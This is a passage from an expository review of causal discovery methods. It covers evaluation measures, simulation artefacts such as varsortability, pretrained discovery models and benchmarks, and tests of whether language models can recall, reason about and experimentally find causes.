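The F1 score, used earlier for detecting rare diseases, also applies to arrows. There are two correct arrows, two false ones and one missing one, so F1 is 4/(4 + 2 + 1) ≈ 0.57. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph, which is 2 here. A good method has a high F1 and a low SHD.

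F1 and SHD can rate methods differently. A method that returns no arrows has an F1 of 0 and an SHD of 3. A method that finds all three true arrows, but also wrongly connects the three remaining pairs, has the same SHD and an F1 of 0.67. SHD therefore tends to favour methods that draw few arrows.

Neither measure reflects how an error would affect someone using the graph. The false arrow from allergy to syrup would not bias any estimate of a total effect, while the reversed arrow suggests that suppressing a cough could prevent lung cancer. Kugler and colleagues therefore also use a measure that counts the pairs of variables for which the graph would lead an analyst to adjust for the wrong variables.

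### Simulations that give away the order

In many simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Variance then tends to increase from causes to effects. In a chain of four variables where every weight is 1.5 and every noise term has a variance of 1, the variances are 1, 3.25, 8.3 and 19.7. Sorting these variables by variance recovers their causal order without any independence tests.

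*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) measured how common this pattern is. It defines varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. At 1, sorting by increasing variance gives a correct causal order, and at 0 it reverses the order. Simulations typically draw weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of those values exceed 1, and such a weight usually makes the effect vary more than its cause. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in the paper's linear simulations and above 0.71 in common non-linear ones.

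Reisach and colleagues then built a deliberately simple method. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and keeps the predictors that help. On the usual simulated tests, it matched NOTEARS and a similar method, both among the best at the time. When the researchers rescaled all variables to the same variance, those two methods recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

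Real data may not have this pattern, and analysts cannot check for it without knowing the graph. The variances depend on the choice of units, as in the earlier example with millimetres and centimetres. Using the same unit for everything doesn't solve the problem. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, and both are measured in centimetres, but the effect may vary much less than the cause.

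Simulated data still contain other clues to the causal order after rescaling. Variables late in the order are often easier to predict from the rest, so a method can sort variables by predictability instead of variance. In a competition on climate data, the size of ordinary regression weights helped show which causal links existed, and simple regression on the raw data outperformed causal discovery algorithms.

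### Models trained on simulated systems

The methods described so far analyse each dataset from scratch. Some newer programs are instead trained on simulations to do causal discovery. Their developers generate many random graphs, simulate data from each, and train a neural network to predict the graph from the data. Given a new dataset, the network estimates the probability of every possible arrow without a separate search. AVICI, from 2022, is an early example, and TabCausal and FoundCause appeared in 2026.

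*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a network with about 139 million adjustable numbers, trained on simulated systems with 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 records each. Besides the raw data, the network receives 45 statistics about each pair of variables, such as their correlation and signs of asymmetry between them. The developers also trained a version without these statistics, and its average F1 on their test datasets was 0.169, compared with 0.531 for the full network. The network therefore depends heavily on the kinds of evidence that older methods use.

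The causal hierarchy theorem still applies to networks trained on simulations. If a chain and a fork produce identical data, the network's answer can only reflect how often each occurred among its training systems. Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the training data act as a prior assumption about the system under study.

One paper compared FoundCause with 18 other methods on 14 datasets, some real and some partly simulated. FoundCause had the highest average F1, 0.531, but was the best method on only three datasets. An older search method called GRaSP averaged 0.516, PC about 0.45, and NOTEARS and two versions of LiNGAM between 0.30 and 0.33. Using correlations alone gave 0.30.

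It also predicts which pairs of variables have a hidden common cause. Its F1 for these pairs was 0.30 on simulated systems like those it was trained on, but only 0.09 when the researchers hid 15% of the variables in the 14 test datasets. FCI scored 0.06, so neither method can reliably show whether an important cause is missing from the data.

High scores are also hard to interpret if the test resembles the training data. A model may do well on a simulated test because its developers used a similar simulator to train it. Once a test is public, later developers can train on the test itself.

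### A test with 1,200 simulated systems

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, try to make such comparisons more informative by using three families of simulated systems:

- **Random systems:** 1,000 systems with 10 to 100 variables and many kinds of graphs, equations and noise.
- **Everyday processes:** 100 systems with meaningful variables. In one of them, wildfire smoke triggers an official warning, people stay indoors or use air filters, and the smoke they inhale affects their symptoms.
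- **Scientific formulas:** 100 systems built around equations, such as the one that converts a barometer reading into air pressure at sea level.

They made half of each family public and kept the other half for later tests. They gave each method 1,000 observational records per system and averaged its scores over five runs. A control method puts the variables in a random order and predicts each one from those before it. The table gives F1 first and SHD second. GIES is a version of GES that can also use data from experiments.

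| Method | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 / 218.0 | 0.25 / 93.2 | 0.20 / 108.3 |
| PC | 0.31 / 115.4 | 0.33 / 33.5 | 0.22 / 31.1 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 / 109.6 | 0.20 / 38.9 | 0.24 / 34.7 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 / 104.2 | 0.20 / 38.1 | 0.18 / 35.2 |
| GIES | 0.48 / 123.6 | 0.55 / 33.4 | 0.47 / 36.7 |
| AVICI | 0.32 / 104.5 | 0.28 / 35.5 | 0.33 / 31.8 |
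| TabCausal | 0.50 / 93.6 | 0.42 / 36.1 | 0.47 / 29.5 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 / 80.8 | 0.63 / 26.8 | 0.52 / 33.4 |

By F1, NOTEARS was no better than the control in any family, and LiNGAM was worse than the control in two of the three. By SHD, both were far better than the control, which draws many false arrows. But an SHD of 38 for the everyday processes is not impressive, because these systems have between 25 and 67 arrows, so an empty graph's SHD would also average between 25 and 67.

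The ranking also changes between families. TabCausal had a slightly higher F1 than GIES on random systems, but a much lower one on everyday processes. AVICI scored lower than PC on everyday processes but higher on scientific formulas. PC's scores also depend on how the benchmark converts the undirected edges in PC's output into arrows.

Most of the systems violate LiNGAM's assumptions, so these results do not show that it fails when those assumptions hold. Compared with other methods, it did best on linear effects. The low scores still matter to an analyst who doesn't know whether the effects in a dataset are linear.

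In a separate test on systems with 30 variables, most of the improvement from adding data came between 100 and 1,000 records, and LiNGAM and NOTEARS barely improved. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 observational records with experimental ones raised the F1 of GIES from 0.47 to 0.52 on scientific formulas, but made no difference on random systems.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained models did better on test systems that resembled their training data. For each model, they separated the kinds of graphs, equations and noise that its developers had documented in training from the kinds they had not. FoundCause's F1 was about 60% higher than the average of four graph-search methods on both documented and undocumented kinds. TabCausal's F1 was about 26% above that average on documented kinds and 22% above it on undocumented kinds. AVICI's F1 was 25% below the average on undocumented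 kinds.

Documented overlap therefore explains little of FoundCause's lead. But this check used only the random systems, and unfamiliar kinds of simulated data may still resemble the training data more closely than real data do. The researchers who ran the comparison also developed TabCausal, so they had no obvious interest in FoundCause coming first.

### Proteins, genes and wind tunnels

The ranking changed again on 13 real datasets, where FoundCause's average F1 was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for TabCausal and 0.39 for CDFM, another pretrained model. In its developers' own tests on 14 datasets, FoundCause scored 0.531. Both figures can be correct, because the two collections overlap only partly and the developers' collection includes partly simulated data. The difference suggests that FoundCause's advantage depends on the choice of datasets.

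Seven of the 13 datasets came with experimental records. One contains measurements of signalling proteins in cells, four concern performance problems in web software, and two come from the Causal Chambers, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel built for testing such methods. Researchers can set some of the tunnels' variables, and the physics of the devices helps them work out which variables affect which. With these records included, TabCausal had the highest average F1 on the seven datasets, 0.46. AVICI also improved with them, but GIES hardly changed, although it can use experimental data too.

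An F1 score on real data measures agreement with a published graph, which may be wrong. For most of these datasets, the graph comes from experts or earlier experiments, and nobody has independently verified every arrow.

Biologists can check some arrows by experiment. CausalBench, which Chevalley and colleagues published in 2025, uses data from experiments that perturb genes in single cells. If an arrow runs from one gene to another, perturbing the first should change the activity of the second. But this change doesn't show that the arrow is direct, because the first gene may act through a third.

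Even with experiments, the choice of measure can affect the conclusion. In the related task of predicting how cells respond to perturbations, simple methods scored as well as deep neural networks until researchers recalibrated the measures with positive controls (cases where a good method should succeed) and negative controls (cases where there is nothing to find).

### Company decisions and their effects

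Much of the data people want to analyse is less convenient than wind tunnel measurements. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. They used the companies' official filings to extract 71 types of action, such as starting a share programme or replacing an executive, and 11 financial items, such as revenue and equity. The task was to find which actions directly affect which items.

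Without seeing the data, three annotators judged whether each action directly affects each item. They labelled 222 pairs as direct, 429 as not direct and 130 as uncertain. Excluding the uncertain pairs left 651 for scoring. The main measure is AUROC within action, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It is the probability that, for a given action, a method ranks an item the action directly affects above one it does not directly affect.

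The six discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700. Cross-correlation, which only measures how an action and an item vary together over the following four quarters, scored 0.824. The researchers chose the settings that gave each method its best score on these labels, although PCMCI+, a variant of PC for time series, was too slow to tune fully. Anyone without labels should therefore expect lower scores. The table shows four of the six methods alongside cross-correlation.

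| Method | AUROC within action | Advantage over shifted dates | AUROC within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| DYNOTEARS (NOTEARS for data over time) | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |
| LiNGAM for data over time | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| Granger test (does the action help predict the item?) | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |

For the middle column, the researchers shifted each company's actions in time by at least five quarters and ran the methods again. After this shift, most effects of an action should no longer appear at the expected time. LiNGAM still scored 0.643, so most of its original 0.700 reflects lasting differences between companies that take certain actions and those that don't.

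The last column also removes the advantage of knowing which items are affected most often. For example, only two of the 66 scored pairs involving "other comprehensive income" are direct, so a method can do well within any action by ranking such items last. The researchers got 0.860 without using any company data, by scoring each pair according to how many other actions directly affect the same item.

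Ranking different actions on the same item makes this strategy useless. Cross-correlation's score then falls to 0.643 and the best discovery method scores 0.579, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is also strict, because it discards real effects that many actions share. The results are good evidence that these discovery methods did not beat cross-correlation, but only weak evidence that they are worse at identifying which actions affect a given item.

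### Why the effects were hard to find

One reason is that the actions are rare. The typical action occurred 620 times in almost 90,000 company-quarters, and the rarest only 24 times. An average over n events has a random error of roughly 1/√n standard deviations. With 200 events this is 0.07, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from random error.

The researchers checked this by adding artificial effects of 0.1 standard deviations to the real data. With 200 events, a simple comparison of companies with and without the action detected the effect 47% of the time. It needed about 752 events to detect the effect 80% of the time. Of the 71 actions, 40 had fewer events than that, and these 40 account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. A better discovery algorithm could not make up for this lack of data.

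Companies also tend to take several actions at once. The typical action fell in the same quarter as another action by the same company 89% of the time, and if two actions always occur together, nobody can separate their effects. Extreme values added to the difficulty. Even after the researchers trimmed the outliers, the most extreme 1% of records accounted for 27% to 76% of the total squared variation, depending on the item.

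Jonnalagedda and colleagues gave a statistical test the experts' graph to see whether the difficulty lies in finding the right graph. If this graph is complete and there are no hidden common causes, an action should be independent of any item it does not directly affect, once the test conditions on that item's direct causes. Conditioning should therefore make it easier to tell "direct" pairs from "not direct" ones. But for items such as revenue and cash flow, AUROC within action fell from 0.647 to 0.533. Depending on how the researchers prepared the data, 64% to 83% of the associations that the test had found among "not direct" pairs remained after conditioning.

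The experts may have missed some causes, something unrecorded may affect both actions and finances, or the test may be unsuitable. The study cannot fully separate these explanations. The three annotators judged whether an accounting mechanism exists, not whether an action had a measurable effect, and they all agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. But their disagreement probably explains little of the problem, because the simple comparison of companies with and without an action scored 0.658 on all pairs and 0.647 on the pairs with unanimous labels. This check would not detect a mistake that all three annotators made.

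### Assumptions chosen by convention

Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has many methods but no agreed standards for judging the assumptions behind them. Their main example is faithfulness, which PC and GES rely on. An alternative, covariance-faithfulness, concerns only correlations. It requires two variables to be uncorrelated, after linear adjustment for any set of others, exactly when the graph implies they are independent given that set.

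Neither faithfulness nor covariance-faithfulness implies the other. In the earlier example where a drug's effect cancelled out, non-normal noise made the data faithful but not covariance-faithful. Kugler and colleagues construct another system that is covariance-faithful but not faithful. Researchers cannot test either assumption. If there are no hidden common causes, either one is enough to identify the equivalence class from unlimited data. Most of the theory uses faithfulness, but Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason for this preference.

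Simulated tests add unstated assumptions. Kugler and colleagues compared FLOP, which searches for the equivalence class, with a version of LiNGAM. They simulated 1,000 records on 50 variables, with linear effects and non-normal noise. These data met LiNGAM's assumptions, so it should have been able to find every arrow. FLOP can find only the class, and the researchers picked a graph from it at random.

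FLOP nevertheless did better on random graphs with about four connections per variable. The equivalence classes of such graphs are often very small, so picking a member at random causes few errors. On chains without colliders, where the class has 50 members, FLOP found the right connections but picked their directions at random, and LiNGAM did better. FLOP also did worse when the graphs had more connections, while LiNGAM failed when the noise was close to normal. Whoever designs a test can therefore largely determine which method does better by choosing the graphs and the noise.

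They therefore want researchers to present the design of a test as a set of assumptions, and to vary it until each method fails. They doubt that a neutral test is possible. For example, one simulator that removes the pattern in the variances also makes weak dependences more common, which disadvantages methods that rely on faithfulness.

They even ask why researchers treat varsortability as a flaw in simulations instead of an assumption that methods could use, since there is some evidence of similar patterns in real data. Reisach and colleagues caution that an analyst usually cannot tell which units are right. Faithfulness does not have this problem, because changing units does not change independences. The order in which events happened is a better candidate, as Kugler and colleagues also suggest. Researchers often know it, and it does not depend on units.

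### Where discovery has worked

Causal discovery has been more successful with narrower questions, such as which of two variables causes the other. The Tübingen pairs are pairs of real variables for which researchers know the answer. FoundCause got the direction right for 78 of 102 pairs, or 76%, where guessing would get about half. Some of the pairs come from the same source, and its accuracy was 68% when these counted for less. Two older methods designed for pairs did slightly better on that measure, at 69% and 70%. This task is much easier than recovering a whole graph, because it involves only two variables and two possible answers.

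Causal discovery can also help researchers decide which experiments to do, as in the thale cress study mentioned earlier. The researchers did not need a completely correct graph, because the method only had to narrow down a long list of genes, and a wrong suggestion meant only one unsuccessful experiment.

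## Can language models supply the causal knowledge?

The Pittsburgh records made asthma look protective for people with pneumonia, and doctors had to point out the danger. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including medical writing, so a language model might have produced the same warning. It might also help with causal discovery, where outside knowledge can settle the direction of arrows when the data can't.

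Researchers disagree about whether language models can supply causal knowledge, because they learn to predict text, and predicting from observational data does not generally reveal causes. But text can report what people learned by intervening. The sentence "smoking causes lung cancer" sums up decades of research, and a model that learns to predict it picks up a causal claim that a table of smokers and patients could not have established alone. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what one can infer from observing a system, but it does not limit what one can learn from people who have experimented on it.

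### The dispute about causal parrots

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong results for GPT models that judged cause and effect from variable names, without any data. For example, the names "altitude" and "temperature" are enough to tell which affects the other. In the same year, Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without having a causal model. Both accounts could explain the same correct answer, but they differ over what to expect when nobody has written the answer down.

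Lampinen and colleagues' work on passive learning, mentioned earlier, suggests a third possibility. Their agent learned a strategy for experimenting from recorded examples alone. A language model trained on descriptions of experiments might similarly learn how to find causes that do not appear in its training text.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that language models are unsuited to the task in principle. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it. If a sentence says that rain made the ground wet, so people walked carefully, the model uses the rain as well as the wet ground to predict how people walked, although the rain adds no information once we know the ground is wet. This shows that training does not force a model to organise its predictions along a causal graph, but a trained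 model may still have causal knowledge, since people also learn causes from textbooks they read one word at a time.

The evidence concerns three abilities: recalling known causes, reasoning from a description of a system, and choosing experiments. A model can be good at one and bad at another.

### Recalling known causes

Many early tests used a public collection of causal graphs, some from the 1990s. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, checked whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised the graphs. Given only a graph's name and its variables, the model reproduced every arrow of three small graphs. On three larger graphs, its F1 score was between 0.36 and 0.49.

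They then collected four graphs that experts had published after the tested models were trained. On one of these, about Alzheimer's disease, a method that builds a graph from a language model's answers had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.93 on Asia, an old graph of similar size. Some of this gap may be due to how the Alzheimer's graph was made. It contains the arrows that at least two of five experts drew, and the experts disagreed a great deal, so a single expert might also have scored well below 1 against it.

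The language model could not have memorised the Alzheimer's graph, but it may have memorised individual facts, such as that age affects brain volume. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this would still be useful, because most studies combine familiar variables with new ones. A researcher who only wants the familiar part filled in has little reason to mind if the model is repeating facts from its training data.

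*DMCD* (2026) presents a causal discovery method that starts from descriptions of the variables. It reports no sign that its language model had memorised the test graphs when the model was asked to complete sentences from the papers that used them and to identify those papers from lists of variables. But a model could fail both tests and still have learned which variables cause which, just as a doctor may know that smoking causes cancer without being able to name the study.

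Srivastava and colleagues used models from GPT-4's generation or earlier, so their scores do not show how much the strongest models of 2026 can recall.

### Reasoning from a given description

Researchers can separate reasoning from recall by describing a causal system in the question itself. CLadder, a program from 2023, generates such yes-or-no questions from small causal graphs and probabilities. Clarke, Karn and colleagues used it to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). GPT-4 answered 71% correctly. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.5 reached 95% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%.

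However, many of CLadder's questions can be answered with shortcuts. A typical question gives the chance of recovery with and without a drug, and asks whether taking the drug would raise the chance. Comparing the two numbers is nearly always enough, although in principle the answer depends on the causal graph, because a confounder could reverse the comparison. For questions about colliders, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not". Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question and the order of its numbers. The model was right 87% of the time.

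Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph and the background from CLadder's questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still did 11 to 21 percentage points better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

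Their figures suggest that this is not the whole explanation. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 94% and 93%. On the collider questions, where the shortcut is easiest, the random forest scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 70%. A person without the graph may also reasonably guess that there is no confounder, so a correct guess without the graph does not show that the model ignores the graph when it has one.

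Clarke and colleagues also report that the same models do no better than guessing on CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 52%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. The models' skill may not transfer, but it is odd that a model should answer 93% of one set of short counterfactual puzzles correctly and do no better than guessing on another. Clarke and colleagues did not check CounterBench's answer key, so a faulty key or an unsuitable format remains a possible explanation.

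Another way to test for parroting is to replace familiar names. Yu and Zhou (*Caliper*, 2026) changed words like "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions to X₁ and X₂ and kept the graph and the numbers the same. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, when guessing would score 50%. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. The small models' accuracy fell most on subjects with well-known causes, such as vaccines, and did not fall on questions that were only about correlations.

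On two other tests, the larger models lost 29.6 and 18 points. These losses are harder to interpret because the questions contained no causal graph and the researchers replaced every noun. Once "match" has been replaced with X₁, for example, nobody can work out what would have happened if it had been wet.

In the main comparison, all of Yu and Zhou's models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. None was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. By contrast, Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder questions with nonsense words and 94.7% on ordinary ones. So it did not need familiar names, but it could still have used shortcuts such as comparing two numbers, which works equally well with nonsense words.

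*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 4,145 short passages instead of graphs. It included only pairs of events that three language models had labelled as causally unrelated without seeing the passage, so recall should not help. Each passage came with three multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, identified the stated cause in about 93% of cases and correctly predicted the result of a new action in 82%. On counterfactual questions, GPT-5 was right in 72% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 73%.

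One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while the damage to the heart grew. A model should be able to infer that earlier treatment would have reduced the damage. Other passages may not settle what would have happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the counterfactual questions, and people edited and filtered them, so some of the errors may be disagreements with a debatable answer. An easy test, on the other hand, can overstate a model's ability. According to *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), the strong counterfactual results of Kıcıman and colleagues came from questions that mostly state a single event and ask what would have happened without it.

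### Knowing when there is no answer

The most informative test of reasoning in the strongest models also includes questions that the data cannot answer. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) invented causal systems and generated a table of data and a story describing the causes for each one. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, took an exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200, three times each. They could write and run code to analyse the data.

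Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that the data determine an effect when they do not. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has recorded it. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. Comparing farmers who get different subsidies can reveal something about fields where the subsidy changed the farmer's decision, but without further assumptions it does not give the average effect of irrigation on all fields. The models' false claims usually involved an instrument like this one.

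GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the yes-or-no decisions right on the first exam, including decisions about whether to answer at all, and 90% on the harder one. Claude Fable 5.1 got 69% and 85%. The 69% includes tasks that the provider's safety filter blocked, and Leban and colleagues removed such tasks from the harder exam beforehand. Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), got 59% and 47%.

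All the models were overconfident about the size of effects. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Three quarters of the intervals that missed had roughly the right centre but were too narrow.

Leban and colleagues report that results stayed stable when they changed only the story and the variable names. Together with the CLadder results for GPT-5.5, this is evidence that strong models can do more than repeat familiar causal claims. It does not rule out that the models learned patterns common to many such exercises.

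Training on artificial systems may also improve causal reasoning. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the correct answer to any causal question about it, including counterfactuals. The variables had meaningless names, so knowledge of the world could not help. Astorga and colleagues report that models trained on these questions improved on medical questions and on other researchers' tests, and outperformed larger models from the same family that lacked this training. The improvement on other tests matters because training on CLadder mostly improves scores on CLadder itself. Clarke and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 16,000 CLadder questions and raised all their CLadder scores above 94%, but versions trained on 4,000 questions scored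 only 59% to 72% on CounterBench.

### Choosing experiments

Scientists studying a new system have no textbook or story that states the causes. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether language models can find causes by experimenting. In each simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, output has dropped for an unknown reason. The model can change about 25 controls and run up to 15 experiments, and must recommend a repair. An answer passes if the repair achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and the model explains the causes well enough. The researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses does not help.

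GPT-6 Astra gave acceptable answers in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs on 54 systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. These figures are imprecise. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs. The table shows how many investigations reached each stage in the first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the cause of the problem.

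| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models usually found a control that mattered, but often missed the right dose or a second control that had to change with it. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes had reduced the output. Models that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time.

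A simple program without a language model found a working repair in 51% of systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, though the program could not explain the causes well. It measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested them in that order. The program kept all its data in memory, while the language models had only their latest result and their own notes unless they retrieved earlier data with code. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's share of acceptable answers rose from 41% to 56%.

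Chen and colleagues also asked causal questions that specified which effect to investigate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on these, scoring up to 90% on the main set, while GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77%, depending on how the researchers organised its work. How well a model answers a well-defined causal question is therefore a poor guide to how well it investigates a failing system, and vice versa.

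*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a similar task with meaningless variable names. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome within a budget. This is hard because changing an indirect cause also changes the outcome. If night shifts cause depression only by disturbing sleep, changing people's shifts will still affect depression. To see that the effect is indirect, a researcher has to hold sleep fixed while changing the shifts.

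Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the models' errors to drawing conclusions without adequate evidence, and few to misreading good evidence. The figure is high partly because they assign each error to the earliest stage where the model went wrong, and a model that never runs the right experiment can't misread its result.

A separate test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports their interpretation more directly. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it was given data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, and in 9 of 15 when the experiments let those variables change. When it had to collect the data itself, it never held the other variables fixed in 15 attempts, even though the researchers had shown it the causal graph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is older and weaker than the leading models in Chen and colleagues' test, so those models may not share this failure.

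Instructions to follow a five-step procedure led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but they still did worse than stronger models. This is some evidence that language models can apply an experimental strategy once someone points them to it. It does not show that they learned the strategy from text alone, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning.

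### Suggestions as prior knowledge

A language model can suggest arrows to a discovery algorithm that also has data, so it doesn't need to find the whole graph itself. Srivastava and colleagues gave the PC algorithm a language model's graph as a starting assumption. On the Alzheimer's graph, the combination had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the language model alone. It also beat PC alone.

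An analyst can treat the suggestions as fixed, so that the algorithm has to include or exclude certain arrows. A less strict option is to add a bonus to the score of any graph that contains a suggested arrow. If the score is the Bayesian information criterion and there are 1,000 records, a bonus of 5 outweighs the penalty of about 3.5 for an arrow that adds one number to the model, so the algorithm will include a suggested arrow even if it does not improve the fit. The penalty grows with the number of records and exceeds the bonus beyond about 22,000, so with enough data the algorithm will leave such an arrow out.

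Data cannot correct a wrong direction within a Markov equivalence class. In the night-shift example, even a tiny bonus for "depression → poor sleep" makes the algorithm choose the reversed chain over the chain and the fork, however many records there are.

Wu and colleagues object that such suggestions undermine the algorithm's guarantees. With unlimited data and correct assumptions, PC finds the right equivalence class, unless the analyst has imposed a wrong arrow. Earlier research on prior knowledge assumed the knowledge was reliable, but nobody knows how often a language model's suggestions are wrong. Wu and colleagues also report that some published methods look better than they are because their prompts contained parts of the correct answer.

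They also argue that adding the bonus to the score makes no mathematical sense, because the two are on different scales. This is too strong, since by Bayes' theorem adding them is correct if the bonus is the logarithm of the probability one would give the graph before seeing the data. But in practice, a language model's suggestion rarely comes with a trustworthy probability, so the analyst has to guess how large the bonus should be.

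Wu and colleagues would use the language model only to guide the search. It could propose a starting graph or changes to try, but the search would still use the ordinary score to choose the best graph. In their experiments, this was faster than both traditional methods and other methods that use language models, and it found better graphs. A bad suggestion would mostly waste time, although it could still affect the result if the search stops before it reaches the best graph. The method also leaves directions within an equivalence class undecided.

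Researchers can treat a language model's suggestions about cause and effect as hypotheses and test what they imply. For example, they could reject the suggestion that night shifts affect depression only through sleep if the records showed that night shifts and depression were still correlated among people who sleep equally badly. The same records can't show whether depression causes the poor sleep, so researchers would need a trial or data on which came first.

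## How can causal discovery be built into a model, and does it explain better?

A causal graph needs equations before it can make predictions. Developers can build a model around a graph, so that anyone who reads the model also reads a causal account of its subject. In their review, Carloni and colleagues favour approaches that start from causality, including the view that access to a system's causal model already explains the system. The quality of such an explanation depends on where the graph came from and whether it describes the world or only the inside of a neural network.

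### One readable equation per variable

The simplest case is a table with named columns. The developer gets a causal graph from experts, a discovery algorithm or both, then, for each variable, fits an equation that predicts it from its direct causes. Predicting an outcome requires only that outcome's equation. Answering a what-if question also requires recomputing every variable that the changed one affects. The user sees the graph and the equations.

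Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, tried this on a simulated factory. Each record describes a production batch by its size, number of workers, productivity, material properties and energy use. Batch size affects the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. Zapata Gonzalez fitted six kinds of model to 8,000 batches, once with all variables as inputs and once following the causal graph, in which only batch size and productivity directly cause energy use.

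He then asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. For the ordinary models, he changed the batch size to 300 and left the other inputs alone. The table shows the total error as a percentage of total energy use.

| Kind of model | Ordinary test, all variables | Ordinary test, graph | What-if, all variables | What-if, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression (searches for a short formula) | 0.7% | 0.1% | 42.4% | 0.3% |
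| Additive model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Linear regression | 0.7% | 9.5% | 41.5% | 6.2% |
| Neural network | 2.0% | 12.6% | 42.3% | 0.6% |
| Boosted trees | 3.4% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

Without the graph, symbolic regression produced a short formula for energy use that contained productivity and personnel but not batch size, so entering a batch size of 300 did not change the prediction. The formula was easy to read and almost perfectly accurate in the ordinary test, yet a manager who relied on it might have cut staff to save energy. All the ordinary models gave personnel substantial weight because it rises and falls with batch size.

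Zapata Gonzalez took the graph from the equations that generated the data rather than discovering it in the experiment, and he acknowledges that he did not test what happens when the graph is wrong. The what-if figures also come from a single intervention. The graph-based neural network was off by 12.6% on ordinary batches, so its 0.6% error at a batch size of 300 may not hold for other sizes.

A second experiment used four simulated benchmark datasets with four or nine variables, again with the true graphs. The graph-based models had errors of 104% to 109% on what-if questions, compared with 112% to 116% for the ordinary models. A program that always answered zero on the normalised scale would have an error of 100%, so although the graph helped every kind of model, none gave useful answers. Zapata Gonzalez's conclusion that causal models make what-if analysis reliable therefore depends on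 the factory example.

Someone who needs only one effect can do without a full set of equations. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, describes double machine learning, which removes the influence of known confounders by fitting two predictive models. In the earlier drug example, where dose and symptoms were uncorrelated because two effects cancelled out, the method proceeds as follows:

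1. Predict the dose from how ill the patient is, and keep the part of the dose that this prediction misses.
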